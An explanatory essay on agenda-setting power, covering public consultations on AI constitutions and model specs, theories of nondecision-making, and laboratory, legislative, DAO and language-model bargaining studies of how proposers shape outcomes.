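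The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and used that number as the cut-off for the public one. They added the public's statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until the new constitution also had 95 ideas. They wanted to compare the two constitutions fairly, and thought that training was more likely to work if the new one had a similar length and density of ideas. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, many more of the public's statements would have been included.

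Counting ideas instead of statements prevented one kind of manipulation, because ten versions of a popular suggestion could not take ten places on the list. But researchers had to decide which suggestions expressed the same idea. Two did the counting independently, and three merged similar statements, settling disagreements by consensus. They then reworded the results as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

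### What consensus leaves undecided

The researchers had marked eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial. None of the eight clearly reached the final list, although a participant's similar statement about conspiracy theories did. Lack of consensus ruled out both the statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights and the one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

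Users will still ask questions that set liberty against the common good, and the model will answer them from the rest of its training, so leaving out both statements does not make it neutral between the two. Huang and colleagues say that they also left the model to resolve conflicts between the adopted principles. In bargaining terms, the model's existing behaviour is the fallback, and participants did not vote on it.

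Participants agreed about most of the 275 statements, including many that missed the cut-off, so the filter alone did not produce the consensus. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. But many of the statements were very general, and Huang and colleagues note that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. For example, Builders, Preservers and Devotees might all support "Divide space fairly" and still reject one another's plans.

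The consultation changed how the experimental model behaved. About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. In one test, the model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions than a model trained the same way on Anthropic's constitution. It did about as well in language and mathematics. The bias test did not measure how closely either model followed its principles.

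### Who controls the process

A company can give participants equal votes and still decide whether to follow the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, to measure how much power an organisation has handed over. The scale applies separately to each kind of decision, so a company might be at level 2 for releasing models and level 4 for choosing the models' values.

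| Level | What the public process does | Who or what starts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody |
| 1 | Gives advice | The company, when it wishes |
| 2 | Makes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a predetermined method | The company |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company |
| 4 | Makes a binding decision | A condition set in advance, such as the planned release of a model |
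| 5 | Makes binding decisions and governs the rules for making them | The public process itself |

Each process also needs a remit, which defines the question it must answer. At level 1, the company chooses the remit. At level 3, the decision is binding, but only within the remit, so a company that still writes the question could greatly influence the answer. The company therefore gives up most of its agenda power only at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, it can no longer avoid an awkward question by never calling a vote, and at level 5, it can no longer change the procedure by itself. Even then, someone must first decide which subjects to hand over.

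On this scale, Collective Constitutional AI was roughly at level 1, since the organisers chose the question and Anthropic had no obligation to use the answers. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause of the public constitution to train a deployed model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI companies have explored public input on alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

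A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding vote may commit an organisation to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. They want evidence that a process works well before an organisation gives it more power. A company that judged its own consultations could use this requirement as a reason never to move up the scale.

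### OpenAI's consultation

In 2025, OpenAI took a different approach, comparing public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English.

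Participants ranked responses to prompts chosen by OpenAI rather than reviewing the Model Spec directly. Language models wrote the responses, which were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions. Another model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure depends on which prompts it chose and how the ranking model interpreted the document.

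Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting others. It was less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

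OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, lists a clearer rule on political content for broad audiences among the changes OpenAI adopted. OpenAI did not adopt proposals on political content tailored to particular audiences or on erotica for adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says OpenAI deferred the erotica proposal pending more research and product work.

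OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a response that seems harmless in one conversation could help somebody manipulate millions of voters. But the study's design kept participants from considering that risk, and OpenAI then treated their not having considered it as a reason to give their views less weight. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again.

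Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released more of this study's data in *CoVal*. Participants had ranked responses and rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria, but other participants didn't see these. On Polis, by contrast, one person's suggestion could win the support of everyone who voted on it.

In the full version of the data, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that only its writer rated, if their average ratings are the same. People who write new criteria may partly offset this by rating them very highly.

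A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and drops any that conflict. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some people wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. It matched the crowd's overall ranking of new responses on 76% of comparisons, compared with 75% for the full version. But matching the crowd's average ranking is weak evidence of how well a list represents people who disagree with the crowd.

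### When a model writes the options

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes automating both the writing of the options and the vote on them. A language model writes several possible answers to a question, a jury of simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each juror is a reward model, a small program that predicts how a particular person would score an answer.

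Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, which could otherwise split the jurors' votes. Outsiders could inspect the jury, the rankings and the voting rule, which is much harder when a company trains a single model on everyone's pooled feedback. The vote would also be easy to rerun with a different jury.

But the jurors can rank only the answers the model writes. In Freedman's trial version, the model is told to write answers that vary along moral dimensions chosen in advance. If the question were how to use the reachable galaxies, the answers might differ in their emphasis on equality and authority but all involve settling every galaxy. A jury made up entirely of Preservers would still have to choose one of them. Freedman says the answers should ideally be diverse and leaves better ways of selecting them to future work.

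The system also limits which values a juror can have. It first learns a small set of scoring functions from a large group of people, and then represents each person as a weighted mixture of those functions. If *V* is the set of functions and *wₙ* is person *n*'s list of weights, that person's scores are

*Rₙ* = *wₙV*

Freedman wants the system to keep up as society's values change. Adding a new person may take as few as ten comparisons, because the system keeps the functions in *V* fixed and learns only that person's weights. But if a new moral outlook depends on something that no mixture of these functions captures, its supporters will get jurors who misrepresent them. Relearning the functions would help, but it would make the process less efficient.

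Other researchers have AI agents argue on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents with access to interview transcripts discuss AI policy proposals. They are instructed to press for changes early on instead of simply endorsing the current proposal. Later, they may express satisfaction if the proposal has moved towards their priorities, and they should change their position in response to a good argument. These rules are sensible for a constructive discussion, but the people who write them influence how readily each side gives way. A Devotee who would never compromise on worship could be represented by an agent that does.

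## Keeping values off the agenda without a vote

A consultation can filter only the suggestions people make. People may keep a demand to themselves because they expect trouble or defeat, or they may never think of it. Nobody then has to delete a suggestion or block a bill, so the suppression may leave no official record.

### Safe issues

In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed on different issues. Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, and that almost any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it.

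Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power", that anyone who studies only decisions misses half of how power works. A group can also use power to keep threatening matters from coming up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this nondecision-making and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It differs from deciding to do nothing, as a council does when it debates a clean-air rule and rejects it. In nondecision-making, the rule never reaches the council, for instance because residents don't dare to ask for it.

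Bachrach and Baratz built on Schattschneider's idea of the "mobilization of bias", which holds that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out," Schattschneider wrote (quoted in Lukes 2005, *Power*). A space convention that seats delegations by country, for example, would readily hear disputes between countries. A dispute that divides people within every country, such as whether to settle space at all, might have no delegation to raise it, even if nobody designed the seating to keep it out.

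Intimidation is the most obvious way to suppress a demand. Lukes cites Floyd Hunter's 1953 study of a city of half a million people, where leaders used warnings, threats and occasionally violence, and could get an opponent fired. Procedural burdens are less visible. In a small town that researchers called Springdale, custom required unanimous votes on town issues, so one objector could block any proposal. Opponents can also label a demand illegitimate, perhaps by calling the Devotees' wish for temples a private religious matter that has no place in a treaty.

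All of these can lead people to stay silent because they expect to lose. Springdale's school administrators had serious grievances, but they kept quiet, although nobody had ruled against them, because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and mostly weren't professionals.

Anticipating what others will accept can also make an actor look more powerful than it is. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only bills that Congress already likes may win every vote without having any power over it.

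### Demands that people never form

The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because they still looked for people with grievances. In Lukes's account, one party uses power over another when it influences them against their interests, which it can do by shaping what they want. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, or because they think it is natural or divinely ordained. Lukes therefore distinguishes three dimensions of power, which the Devotees' demand for temples in space can illustrate.

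| Dimension | What happens to the demand | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Builders and Preservers vote it down | The vote |
| Second | The Devotees want temples but fear that asking would cost them their place in the talks | Private complaints |
| Third | Schools that the Builders fund teach that worship belongs on Earth, so no Devotee thinks of asking | What similar believers want elsewhere |

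To show that the third dimension is at work, a researcher needs to give good reason to think that the Devotees would otherwise have wanted temples, and to identify how the Builders kept that desire from forming. The researcher doesn't need to find a plot, because Lukes allows that institutions can exercise this kind of power through inaction and without anyone intending it.

The danger is that an outsider will declare what other people "really" want. Lukes answers that the people subject to power must identify their own real interests, by choosing under conditions reasonably free of that power. This safeguard is sensible but can be hard to apply when those conditions have never existed.

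### Dirty air in two steel towns

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail, asked why some American cities were slow to make an issue of their dirty air. Crenson showed that neither pollution levels nor population make-up could fully explain the differences. He compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962.

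US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it passed its air pollution rules. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up in Gary for many years. When campaigners did raise it, executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing. One campaigner thought an open fight would have been more useful. The company influenced the content of the eventual law while taking almost no part in the debate.

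Comparing two cities couldn't show whether the dominant company or the strong party mattered more, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally made it less likely too, because clean air didn't provide the specific favours they traded in. But where industry seemed powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely, which Crenson explained as the party's attempt to gain influence with industry. He also found that cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore dirty air, so promoting one issue may be a way to crowd out another.

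The larger comparison makes the case much stronger, but leaders might call an industry powerful partly because nobody had challenged it. Lukes also assumes that cleaner air didn't have to mean unemployment. Some people in a town so dependent on one employer may still have decided that complaining wasn't worth the risk to jobs.

### A valley with one main landowner

In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) asked why people facing glaring inequality in Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, seemed not to rebel. He looked for hidden forms of power, tracing how corporations had gained control of the land and coal and how that control had affected which issues and voices entered local politics. He concluded that power had kept some grievances out of politics and, at its most extreme, had led people to accept and even defend an unjust situation.

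*In Appalachia*, a Southern Exposure article from the early 1970s, shows how concentrated land ownership was. One London company owned about 85% of the valley, or 50,000 acres, and refused to consider releasing half an acre for a health clinic. One miner and his family had to leave their home in the middle of winter, with three days' notice, to make way for a strip mine. The eviction wasn't a punishment for complaining, but tenants could see what the landowner could do.

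Gaventa argued in *Power and Powerlessness* that powerlessness accumulates, according to Knowt's study notes on the book's first chapter. People who keep losing stop trying, which leaves the winners free to strengthen the barriers and beliefs that protect them. To rebel, people have to recognise a grievance and organise around it before they can win any decision.

The political scientist James Scott later objected that Gaventa may have missed resistance that people hid from researchers as well as elites. Some resistance was already in the open. Southern Exposure reports that local citizens had organised against the low tax valuations of coal land, and that a community group had spent five years trying to get land for homes and industry.

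Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, calls Scott's criticism one of the most useful the book received. Over the previous 40 years, two large community organisations had grown out of activists' research into who owned the land in the area, and had campaigned on mining and unequal taxes. Gaventa notes that anyone who looked only at presidential elections would miss this activity. Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, followed the valley through coal's decline and found new forms of power alongside the old ones.

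### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, objected that for everything that happens, there are infinitely many things that don't, so researchers need some way to choose which of these matter. He was willing to count outcomes that many residents had wanted and failed to get, but not outcomes that an outside observer thought they should have wanted.

Raymond Wolfinger raised a further problem. If a researcher's theory predicts that people will protest and they don't, power may have silenced them, or the theory may be wrong about what they want. Wolfinger (1971) argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that research on nondecisions depends on unrealistic assumptions and on data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data can't support sensible conclusions about who has power. He added that no scholar had done empirical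 research explicitly on the topic, though Crenson's book, with "non-decisionmaking" in its subtitle, came out the same year.

Comparing similar places is the best reply to Wolfinger. Crenson used what people did in East Chicago as evidence that similar people in Gary might have wanted cleaner air, so he didn't have to invent the missing demand. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the places are.

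Researchers can also look for traces of suppressed demands. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but said that a researcher can see the latent issue and the bias that holds it back. In Springdale, for example, researchers found that administrators had real grievances. This method works well for the second dimension but not for the third, since people who never formed a demand have no suppressed demand to find. Bachrach and Baratz later accepted that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree. Lukes rejects that presumption because it rules out manufactured agreement by definition.

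For the third dimension of power, Lukes suggests watching what people do when power weakens or a way out appears. One of his examples is the Indian caste system, which outsiders often thought rested on general agreement. Lower castes frequently adopted Brahmin customs to rise, although the system's rules forbade it. Lukes admits that climbing a hierarchy may be a way of accepting it. He finds it more telling that many Dalits, then called Untouchables, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality.

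Later mobilisation is limited evidence that a demand was suppressed earlier, because organisers can create demands as well as bring out existing ones. The campaigns in Clear Fork Valley show that people there could organise around land and taxes, but not that they would have done so decades earlier if the company had been weaker. Lukes himself says that such evidence can never be conclusive.

Nondecisions can be studied, contrary to what critics claimed, but the successful studies have dealt with fairly easy cases. Hardly anyone disputes that people want to avoid breathing toxic air. It is much harder to show that a community would want to fill a galaxy with temples if it had been educated differently.

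### Suppressed or just rare?

A value system may be missing from talks simply because few people hold it. If a convener invites 1,000 people at random, a view that one person in 10,000 holds has about a 90% chance of being absent. The chance is about 1 in 23,000 for a view that one person in 100 holds, so its absence would need another explanation.

A convener could test whether a barrier suppresses demands by removing it for a randomly chosen half of the people. For example, the convener could ask the 1,000 people which demand matters most to them, and have half answer anonymously and half sign their names. If ten people ask for temples anonymously and only one does so with a signature, fear of being identified is a likely reason. If the numbers are about equal, that fear probably isn't the problem, though a different barrier might be. The same method could test a filing fee or a rule that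 every proposal needs a sponsor.

If almost nobody asks for temples even anonymously, the view may be rare, or someone may be shaping what believers want, which is the third dimension of power. Researchers could then study similar believers outside that influence and check whether demands change when it weakens. The notes on Gaventa's first chapter describe much the same method. They add that if researchers find neither a mechanism nor any sign that people would otherwise act differently, they should conclude that the apparent consensus may be genuine.

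A random sample of 1,000 is too small for very rare views, so the convener would have to seek out the people who hold them. The test also doesn't show why a view became rare. Crenson warned that a narrow agenda can deny minorities the chance to grow into majorities, so a tradition may have few followers today because somebody kept it out of public life generations ago.

### Those who cannot speak for themselves

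Polsby's standard counts only goals that people in the community pursue, so it would leave out future people and animals. Lukes's definition can include them, because A can act against B's interests even if B cannot complain. But including them requires changes to the tests for suppression.

People who don't exist yet can't be intimidated, but their advocates can be, so a convener could run the test on advocates and ask whether researchers or officials who raise the interests of later generations lose money or access. Waiting for future people to mobilise is risky, because they might make their demands only after the first probes had left. Even their approval would be ambiguous, because if the Builders found a colony and educate its children, the children may well approve of what the Builders did.

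Animals avoid injury, and their interest in avoiding it is about as clear as the interest Gary's residents had in clean air. But we can't tell from their behaviour whether there should be more or fewer wild animals in the future. Two people who both claimed to speak for animals could make opposite demands, so a convener who appointed one of them would largely decide which demands counted as the animals' own.

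Lukes's test is hardest to apply to digital minds, if they have interests at all. The test depends on what B would choose independently of A's power, but a designer might have chosen all of a digital mind's wants from the start. Researchers could compare similar systems trained by different developers. If only the systems trained to be content with servitude expressed contentment, their training would help explain why they didn't complain. But researchers still wouldn't know what those systems would want otherwise, and there may be no answer.

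Lukes also holds that someone can exercise power without realising it only if they could have found out the effects of their actions. A drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers, because it could have discovered the danger. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, a developer that could investigate whether its systems have interests but doesn't is in the drug company's position. If no investigation could settle the question, leaving digital minds out of the talks would not count as an exercise of power, although they could lose just as much.

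## How much power agenda setters have in practice

In most models, an agenda setter knows what everyone wants and takes as much as the votes allow. In practice, setters have to guess what others want, and voters may resent a greedy offer or misjudge their own position. Experimenters can assign participants' preferences and choose who sets the agenda, which makes differences in the results easier to explain. Outside the laboratory, capable and ambitious people tend to seek positions with agenda power, and they might have done well without it.

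### A flying club chooses its planes

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were members who had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote, and it chose the fleet Plott and Levine wanted.

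Members can't compare hundreds of fleets two at a time, so they have to vote on groups of fleets, for example by deciding whether the club should own any large planes. Suppose a member values the two fleets in one group at 10 and 0, and both fleets in another group at 6. The member will choose the first group if they judge each group by its best fleet, but the second if they judge by the worst fleet or the average. An agenda that sorts the fleets differently could therefore change the member's vote even if their opinion of each fleet stays the same.

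A single meeting can't show what the club would have done with a different agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran experiments. They concluded that "within a range of circumstances" someone could control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not yet know how wide that range was.

### Committees that settle near the centre

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) studied groups in which nobody controlled the agenda. Each group of five chose a point on a blackboard, and each member earned more the closer it was to their own ideal point. Anyone could propose a point, and voting continued until a majority agreed to stop.

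In one version of the experiment, there was a point that no other could defeat, and the groups usually ended at or near it. In another, the experimenters moved one person's ideal point slightly, so that every point could lose to some other. The groups still finished close to the same place, even though McKelvey's theorem implies that a chain of majority votes could have led almost anywhere.

This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that a path exists, since nobody in these groups had the job of finding it. The small change also left the group with a small yolk, so, on Feld and colleagues' account, each vote could move the outcome only a short distance from the centre.

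The procedure still mattered. Some earlier researchers had ended their experiments as soon as one option beat five others. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed 17 of the 40 outcomes in their first series, if people had otherwise behaved the same way. They also found that groups playing for high stakes behaved quite differently from groups playing for low ones, which is a reason for caution about experiments with small rewards.

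Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated the experiment with 245 participants in groups of five. Some groups stopped when a majority voted to, some after 15 minutes, and others when a chair decided. The chair was always the person whose ideal was furthest from the central point.

A chair with this power effectively has a veto, because no result is final until the chair accepts it. In theory, the group could settle anywhere on the line between the central point and the chair's ideal. Groups with a chair reached better results for the chair than groups without one, and their voting could last more than three times as many rounds. However, chairs who kept their groups voting longer didn't get results closer to their ideals. The computer assigned the positions at random, so the chairs didn't succeed because persuasive people had sought the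 job.

Groups with a 15-minute limit behaved much like groups that voted on when to stop, so participants don't seem to have exploited the deadline. In theory, the first person with a chance to propose should have waited until time had almost run out and then proposed their own ideal. The experiment doesn't directly test Ali and colleagues' model, in which one setter makes every proposal, because the computer drew a new proposer for each round.

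*Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared committees under simple majority rule with committees under closed rules. Both kinds of committee chose outcomes fairly close to the core, the set of outcomes that no group able to replace them would want to replace. This supports using the formal rules as a starting point for predicting what a committee will do.

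### Setters who have to bargain

The economist William Niskanen argued that a government bureau that controlled the agenda could impose whichever option it liked best among those the legislature preferred to the status quo. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested this by giving one person the sole right to make proposals. That person could bargain with the voters but could not impose their own favourite. A sense of fairness could explain this, either by restraining the setter or by leading voters to reject a greedy offer.

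Loyalty may restrain setters too. In *Getting to the Core*, Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996) studied groups with two agenda setters and two issues. A norm against joining a coalition that would harm one's earlier partners fitted how coalitions formed and broke up, while self-interest and fairness to the whole group did not.

Such a norm would have changed the earlier example, in which the Builders reached 90 units in four votes. If they had been unwilling to turn on the Preservers after the first vote, the process would have stopped at 50–50–0. The norm would have protected the Preservers but not the Devotees.

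Returning favours can also protect an agenda setter from punishment. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals, sometimes in an order chosen by a chair. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

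Adding a second agenda setter may not solve the problem. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, ran three-person committee games with competing proposers and found that duplicating the proposer's role was not enough.

People may also fail to notice that someone is steering them. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, showed that a designer could move a group's decision towards the designer's own preferences by choosing its subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The participants thought the process was fair, so asking the parties to a settlement whether the procedure was fair would be a poor test of whether somebody had rigged it.

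### How much a proposer keeps

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a fully patient proposer dividing a prize among three people should keep two-thirds. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with at most three rounds in which nobody knew who would propose next. Student proposers at the University of California, Irvine, kept well under half of the prize on average when their first offers passed.

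Agranov and colleagues also tested whether proposers take less out of fairness or confusion. They compared games with one, two and three rounds in which players knew the next proposer in advance. In all three, if every player reasoned perfectly, the proposer could keep at least 95% of the prize by finding the partner in the weaker position.

That partner is easy to find when there is only one round. If the vote fails, the proposer and one other player get 5% each, and the third player gets 90%. The proposer should make an offer to the other player who would get 5%.

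With two rounds and the same fallback, the two players without the 90% fallback take turns proposing. If the first offer fails, the second proposer can keep 95% by giving the first proposer 5%, which leaves nothing for the player with the 90% fallback. That player is therefore the weaker partner and should accept almost anything in the first round. In the three-round version, everyone's fallback is zero, and the weaker partner is whoever will not propose next.

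The table shows how often accepted first offers gave equal or nearly equal amounts to every player who received a share. Such offers include equal thirds and splits that gave two players half each and the third nothing.

| Rounds | Proposer's share in theory | Equal splits at Caltech | Equal splits at Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 22% | 13% |
| Two | 100% | About 26% | About 48% |
| Three | 100% | 52% | 81% |

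Students were willing to exploit one another when they could see how. In the one-round game at Caltech, 86% of proposals gave a meaningful share to only one other player. That player was always the weaker partner, and the proposer kept 77% on average. At Irvine, almost all such proposals in the one-round game also gave the share to the weaker partner, but in the two-round game nearly two-thirds gave it to the stronger one.

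Voters also changed as the game grew more complicated. At Caltech, fairness affected votes in the three-round game, but there was no sign that it did in the one-round and two-round games. Given how others voted, offering an equal split was close to the best strategy for many proposers.

A simple calculation shows why a confused proposer might offer half even without caring about fairness. Suppose the proposer thinks a partner's minimum acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An offer of *x* then has a probability *x* of passing. If the proposer expects to get *d* after a rejection, the average payoff is

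*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)*d*

This is highest when *x* = (1 − *d*)/2. A proposer who expects nothing after a rejection should offer half, and one who expects 20% should offer 40%.

Equal splits often left someone out. When the first proposer in the three-round game at Caltech knew that someone else would propose next, 77% of proposals still gave a meaningful share to only one other player. The Devotees might therefore get nothing even if complexity stops the Builders from taking 99 units.

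The experiment assigned the role of first proposer at random, which separates the advantage of proposing from the proposer's skill. The comparison between universities is weaker evidence because their students may differ in more than mathematical ability, but it fits the idea that better reasoning helps proposers exploit weak partners. If that idea is right, giving every party an AI adviser that could analyze the game might make the division less equal.

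### School budgets in Oregon

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an official can win a larger budget when the fallback is worse. They looked for this effect in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval to raise more than a legal limit. If voters kept refusing, a district could raise no more than that limit, which was enough to run the schools in some districts but would have forced schools to close in others.

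If the setter model is right, districts with a disastrously low limit should spend more, whereas the limit would make no difference if the median voter got their preferred budget. Romer and Rosenthal's evidence supported the setter model.

A legal formula based on past taxes set the limit, so a superintendent couldn't choose a lower one before a vote. That makes it easier to attribute the higher spending to the fallback. But the districts with low limits weren't chosen at random. Some might have been growing unusually fast, for instance, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. Oregon districts could also hold several votes in a year, so rejecting a budget was less final than in the model, which assumes a single offer.

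### Committee chairs, donors and parties

*Cardinals or Clerics?* (Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, 2016) tests whether important committee positions help members of Congress bring more federal money to their districts. Members who are good at getting money may also be good at getting the positions, so the paper compares the same members with and without a given position.

Joining an important committee brought in little extra money. Chairing a subcommittee of the Appropriations Committee, which allocates federal spending, brought in more, but only from programmes the subcommittee oversaw. An ordinary member has a vote, while a chair has much more control over what the committee considers. The difference in funding suggests that agenda power can be worth more than a vote, within the committee's remit.

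Comparing members with themselves over time rules out explanations based on lasting differences between people or districts. It can't fully rule out the effects of changes that coincide with a promotion, such as a member gaining experience.

In *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (2018), Alexander Fouirnaies used a similar approach to study campaign donations to state legislators. Interest groups gave more to legislators who gained positions with procedural power. This is good evidence that donors valued the positions, but less direct evidence of what they got in return.

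Research on state legislatures also suggests that agenda control helps the majority party. A party is "rolled" when most of its members vote against a bill that passes. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman (2013) found that majority parties were rolled less often in chambers where committees could refuse to hear bills, or where majority leaders controlled the calendar. However, majority parties often help write these rules, so a party might have strong agenda powers because it was already united.

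Colorado provides a better test because voters changed the legislature's rules in 1988. A ballot measure required committees to consider every bill and stopped party leaders from blocking bills before they reached the floor. Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins (2010) found that, without this control, the majority party was more likely to see bills pass that most of its members opposed. The measure changed the majority's powers without directly changing legislators' views, although other parts of Colorado politics could have changed at the same time.

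### The author's advantage in online votes

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, has no board or chief executive in charge. Its members hold digital tokens, and those with more tokens usually have more votes. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on the platform Snapshot between 2020 and 2023. On Snapshot, a proposal's author writes the options, sets their order and can vote like any other member. Other voters can normally see the author's vote and the running total.

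An option's share of the vote was 58.8 percentage points higher if the proposal's author had voted for it than if the author hadn't. Options that approved the proposal received 27.1 points more than those that didn't, and options listed first received 7.7 points more than those listed second. Each estimate adjusts for the other two features and for lasting differences between organisations.

The 58.8-point figure overstates how much other people follow authors. About a quarter of the options in the main sample come from proposals with fewer than two votes, and an author who is the only voter always wins. Excluding these proposals reduces the advantage to 39.7 points.

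Balietti and colleagues also examined proposals on which both the proposer and other people voted. The proposer's preferred option had an advantage of 45.6 points, or 29.7 points without the proposer's own votes. With those votes excluded, the advantage was 42.4 points when the proposer's option came first on the list and 17.6 points when it didn't. Proposers chose the order themselves, so they may have put an option first when they expected it to win.

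In proposals with at least ten voters, more than half of proposal authors voted first, so authors don't seem to have simply waited to see which option was ahead. But they may already have learned what others wanted from online discussions, and proposals that did badly there may never have reached a formal vote. The study therefore can't show how many votes changed because an author supported an option.

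Even if authors changed votes, some of that influence would be persuasion rather than agenda power. An author who understands a technical proposal may help other members vote well. The advantage was only 27 to 33 points in the largest financial organisations, where members had more at stake and so more reason to examine proposals themselves.

### Language models that represent groups

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each trying to get the best result for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan, and another then put one plan to a vote of all three. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback.

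The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second representative voted against the proposed plan, so all three groups got the fallback. A record of the vote would show only that this representative blocked a deal. But the representative had already asked for a plan that would have helped everyone, and the proposer kept it off the ballot. The proposer could also have offered the other compromise, which was better for its own group than the requested plan.

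In each of 60 such games, the representative at risk of a loss asked for a plan that helped everyone. To do this, it only had to ask for its favourite plan, because the other options were the fallback and a plan that made its group worse off.

Fuad Ali then tested whether it would help the proposer to see how many groups would gain from each plan. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the plan needed three votes, but only one copy saw these counts. The groups reached agreements that helped everyone in 31 games when the proposer saw the counts, compared with 6 when it didn't. The games were otherwise the same for both copies, so the counts very likely caused most of the difference.

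Even so, a proposer choosing plans at random would do about as well as 31 out of 60, because two of the four plans helped everyone. Always putting the requested plan to the vote would have given the representatives a plan that helped everyone in all 60 games, though Fuad Ali did not test that rule. The voters might well have approved those plans, since they approved all 37 such plans that proposers offered. They also blocked all 83 offers that would have harmed the requesting group.

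A separate study with a different model, GPT-4.1, compared majority rule with unanimity in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and all 15 left some group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone.

Each of these 12 games had eight plans, only one of which helped everyone, and under unanimity the other representatives never asked for it in their counteroffers. So although representatives always asked for the compromise in the four-plan games, they may not do so when there are more plans. In a real negotiation, somebody would also have to invent the compromise before anyone could ask for it.

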